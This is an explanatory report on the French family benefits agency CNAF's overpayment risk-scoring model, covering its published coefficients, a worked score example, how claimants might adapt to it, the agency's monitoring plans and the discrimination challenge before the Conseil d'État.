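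Since March 2025, forms for the RSA, a minimum income, and the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for people on low pay, have arrived with most income already filled in from payroll and social security data. Because of this reform, CNAF built two models, one with 17 variables for the months before it and one with 11 for the months after. A household's score covers 24 months and weights each model by how many of those months it covers. In most of France the two models counted equally in March 2026, and from March 2027 only the second will count.

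### From odds ratios to a score

For each variable, the note gives an odds ratio, the number by which a situation multiplies the odds of a large overpayment. It doesn't give the intercept, so a calculation from the note has to assume a starting point. Suppose a household with an odds ratio of 1 on every variable has a 5% chance of such an overpayment. The second model would treat a less simple household like this:

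| Situation added | Odds ratio | Odds so far | Chance of a large overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (assumed baseline) | – | 0.053 | 5.0% |
| Partner without work | 1.3 | 0.068 | 6.4% |
| Benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.8 | 0.123 | 11.0% |
| *Prime d'activité* above €250 a month | 2.6 | 0.320 | 24.3% |
| Child over 19 at home | 2.1 | 0.672 | 40.2% |
| Repeated downward corrections of pre-filled income | 2.9 | 1.950 | 66.1% |

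The last figure would be 43.1% with a baseline of 2%, and 80.5% with a baseline of 10%. The baseline doesn't affect the second model's ranking of households.

The last row applies to people who lower the pre-filled income on at least two quarterly forms, by more than €150 a month on average, when a special unit hasn't verified the change. This multiplies the odds by 2.9, although CNAF's October 2025 minutes, *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), describe it as multiplying the risk by that amount. In the example, the chance rises from 40.2% to 66.1%, a factor of 1.6.

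That odds ratio also rests on indirect evidence. The training files end in March 2023, before anyone had a pre-filled form to correct. CNAF estimated the effect from the later system's income data, apparently by counting any difference between those data and the income people had declared as a correction. Someone who makes a mistake on a blank form may differ from someone who deliberately changes a pre-filled figure, so this is one of the first coefficients an auditor should test on new cases.

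### What each reader receives

Inspectors get a list of households ranked from highest score to lowest. They use it alongside other information and practical needs, such as planning a day's visits, and may skip households near the top. CNAF told the court that inspectors don't see the scores, and its note mentions no reasons attached to individual cases.

The model accounted for 46% of on-site checks, the most intrusive kind, in 2024. CNAF stresses that it prompts fewer than 1% of all checks, but most of the others are automatic comparisons of data. In a study for CNAF, quoted by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, the sociologist Vincent Dubois found that inspectors tended to presume fraud when a household had been selected. One employee described a feeling that an inspector who had been sent had to find something. The published coefficients now let an inspector see that a household ranks high because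 of, for example, its benefit amounts and an adult child, neither of which suggests dishonesty.

The ethics committee, which includes outside experts, claimants' associations, board members and agency staff, saw much more, and did so before the model went into use. In June 2025, members asked the agency to justify each variable and to explain why some groups ranked high so often (CNAF, *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes*, 2025). In October they received the second model and a study of the groups most common among high scores, and were told that the new model had found large overpayments more reliably than the old one in tests. One objection was that the committee should look at people whose low scores let them avoid these checks altogether, as well as people checked too often.

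After consulting the committee, CNAF chose three things to monitor:

- the share of different groups among the households checked, covering seven legal grounds of discrimination as well as students and the self-employed;
- the number of checks the model prompts;
- the share of files left unchecked after several months, by score and by group.

CNAF also plans to compare the model's results with random selection and with choosing the households that receive the most money. The second comparison is useful because a complicated model should at least outperform such a simple rule.

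When France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, certifies the accounts, it examines whether the yearly random sample is representative and whether staff follow the checking procedure. This review gives outsiders some reason to trust the training data and the 18% figure, but it doesn't cover how the model treats people.

The public gets the code, the variables and their coefficients. For each category, the note also gives its share of the sample, how often it coincided with a large overpayment, and CNAF's explanation of the link. A claimant can work out which facts raise her score. But the note doesn't give the model's hit rate, and the October minutes report better performance without figures.

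### Which variables a claimant could change

By the earlier test for gaming, most of the variables in the second model carry little risk.

| Variable | Odds ratio | Can the claimant change it? | Effect on the overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| File managed by a guardianship service | 0.3 | Not in practice | – |
| Child over 19 at home | 2.1 | Only if the child leaves, or by a false statement | A real move removes one source of error |
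| *Prime d'activité* above €250 a month | 2.6 | By claiming less | Falls, but so does the household's income |
| Self-employment in the past 24 months | 1.8 | By hiding it | May create or increase one |
| Repeated downward corrections | 2.9 | By correcting less, less often or not at all | Depends on whether the corrections were true |

People who hide self-employed earnings already have a strong reason to, because lower declared income can mean higher benefits. Learning that the model multiplies the odds by 1.8 adds little to that reason. False answers about child maintenance don't help either in the first model, because the odds ratio is 1.9 whether claimants report receiving some or none.

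Corrections of pre-filled income are different, because claimants control them directly and now know the limits. A person who understates income by €140 a month stays below the €150 limit. A person who makes one large false correction a year also avoids triggering the variable, which requires two. But both limits come from the model's target of €600 over six months, so someone who cheats within them will often get a smaller or shorter overpayment than the model is designed to find.

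This disclosure may hurt honest people more than dishonest ones. Suppose an employer overstates a worker's pay by €200 a month for two quarters. The worker should correct both forms, but if she knows that this could bring an inspector to her home, she may accept a lower benefit instead. CNAF says that corrections are rare and usually wrong, which justifies some suspicion but doesn't help the minority whose corrections are right. If the special unit verified more corrections, fewer honest corrections would raise a score.

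Knowing the timing of checks could help a cheat more than knowing any of the model's coefficients. From March 2026, CNAF leaves at least 24 months between two checks prompted by the model, so someone who has just had one knows that the next is far off. That protection is limited, because other kinds of check continue and a later check can look back two years, or longer in cases of fraud.

### No reported gaming so far

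Neither CNAF nor its critics reported any gaming in the documents they published around the release. The last of those documents is dated 30 January 2026, two weeks after the code came out, so the lack of reports is very weak evidence that nobody has adapted. People fill in the income forms every three months, and a change in their behaviour would take at least a few rounds to show.

CNAF could look for gaming in its random checks of 6,000 files a year. It could compare files from after the code's release with files from the months when forms were already pre-filled but the code was still secret. If people were gaming the corrections variable, fewer of those with large overpayments would have made repeated corrections after the release. Comparing with files from before March 2025 would mislead, because pre-filling itself should prevent many errors.

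The sample could reveal only a fairly large change. In the training data, 5% of files fell into the corrections category, and 48% of those had a large overpayment. If the category still made up 5% of files, each year's sample would contain about 300 such files, and a difference of less than eight percentage points between two years in the share with a large overpayment could easily be chance.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

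In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the use of the model. Ten more have since joined them, including trade unions and European rights groups. La Quadrature du Net (2026) welcomed the release of the code but said that transparency alone was not enough, and the coalition still wants a ban.

Publication helped the plaintiffs' case. Within 15 days, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh had gone through the new model variable by variable and listed odds ratios above 1 that he considers direct discrimination based on family situation or economic vulnerability, both protected grounds in French law. CNAF replies that it needs this information to calculate benefits, many of which depend on income and family. The plaintiffs accept that use but object to using the same information to decide whom to inspect.

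The more difficult dispute concerns indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The coalition relies on CNAF's own study from October 2025, which it says recognises discriminatory effects. The study found that single parents, people on low incomes and households with a non-EU national were over-represented among the top 5% of scores in both the old and new models. CNAF gave the study to its ethics committee as evidence and told the committee that over-representation was a statistical finding, not a value judgement. Yet according to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, CNAF also disputed in court that the study was reliable or significant.

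Single parents are the best-documented group. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the record of a meeting on this question, reports that 31% of single-parent households had a large overpayment, compared with 18% of all households. Single parents accounted for 27% of large overpayments, which implies they are about 16% of recipient households. But they made up 40% to 43% of the top 5% of scores, depending on the model, and 49% of the top 1% in the old model.

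The model has no variable for single parenthood, so the difference comes from other facts, such as the benefits these families receive. The gap doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, because a group with a higher average risk can be overrepresented among the highest scores even if every score is accurate. To show whether that explains the gap, CNAF would need to publish how often high scores prove right for single parents and for everyone else.

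The working group also noted that more checks would lower single parents' share of the households checked. CNAF expects to use the model more as pre-filling makes other checks unnecessary. If it checked 138,000 households, about half, or 69,000, would be single-parent families. If it checked 690,000, the share would fall to between 40% and 43%, which would look fairer, but at least 276,000 single-parent families would be checked, four times as many.

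France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, told the court in October 2025 that CNAF had not shown the absence of indirect discrimination. La Quadrature du Net presents this as confirmation of serious discrimination, which goes further than the ombudsman did. The ombudsman's conclusion still matters legally, because once plaintiffs establish facts that suggest discrimination, French law requires the defendant to justify them. The published model has no variable for disability benefits, although La Quadrature du Net's statement lists them among the factors that raise a score.

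The plaintiffs also argue that the score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR, relying on the EU court's 2023 ruling on credit scores. CNAF answers that inspectors decide, and that 37% of the files the old model scored at 0.9 or more went unchecked for a year. But the share checked rose with the score, from 28% of files between 0.6 and 0.7 to 63% of those at 0.9 or more. The working group also recorded that inspectors checked almost every file in the top 1%, so it is hard to argue that the score was only one of many considerations for those households.

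The coalition suggests random checks instead, or a search for patterns of serious fraud that staff have identified. Random selection would treat everyone alike, but only about 18% of checks would find a large overpayment. In the training sample, 42% of households with a *prime d'activité* above €250 had one, so selecting on that amount alone would have found more than twice as many. Pre-filled forms should reduce both figures. CNAF adds that random checks would fall more often on households with no income, which the model tends to rank lower because they have less income to misreport.

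The written stage of the case was due to close at the end of January 2026, and the plaintiffs expected a hearing that spring. By early December 2026, no ruling had been reported. The coalition wants the judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. A referral would delay a decision but could settle the question for benefit agencies in other member states too.
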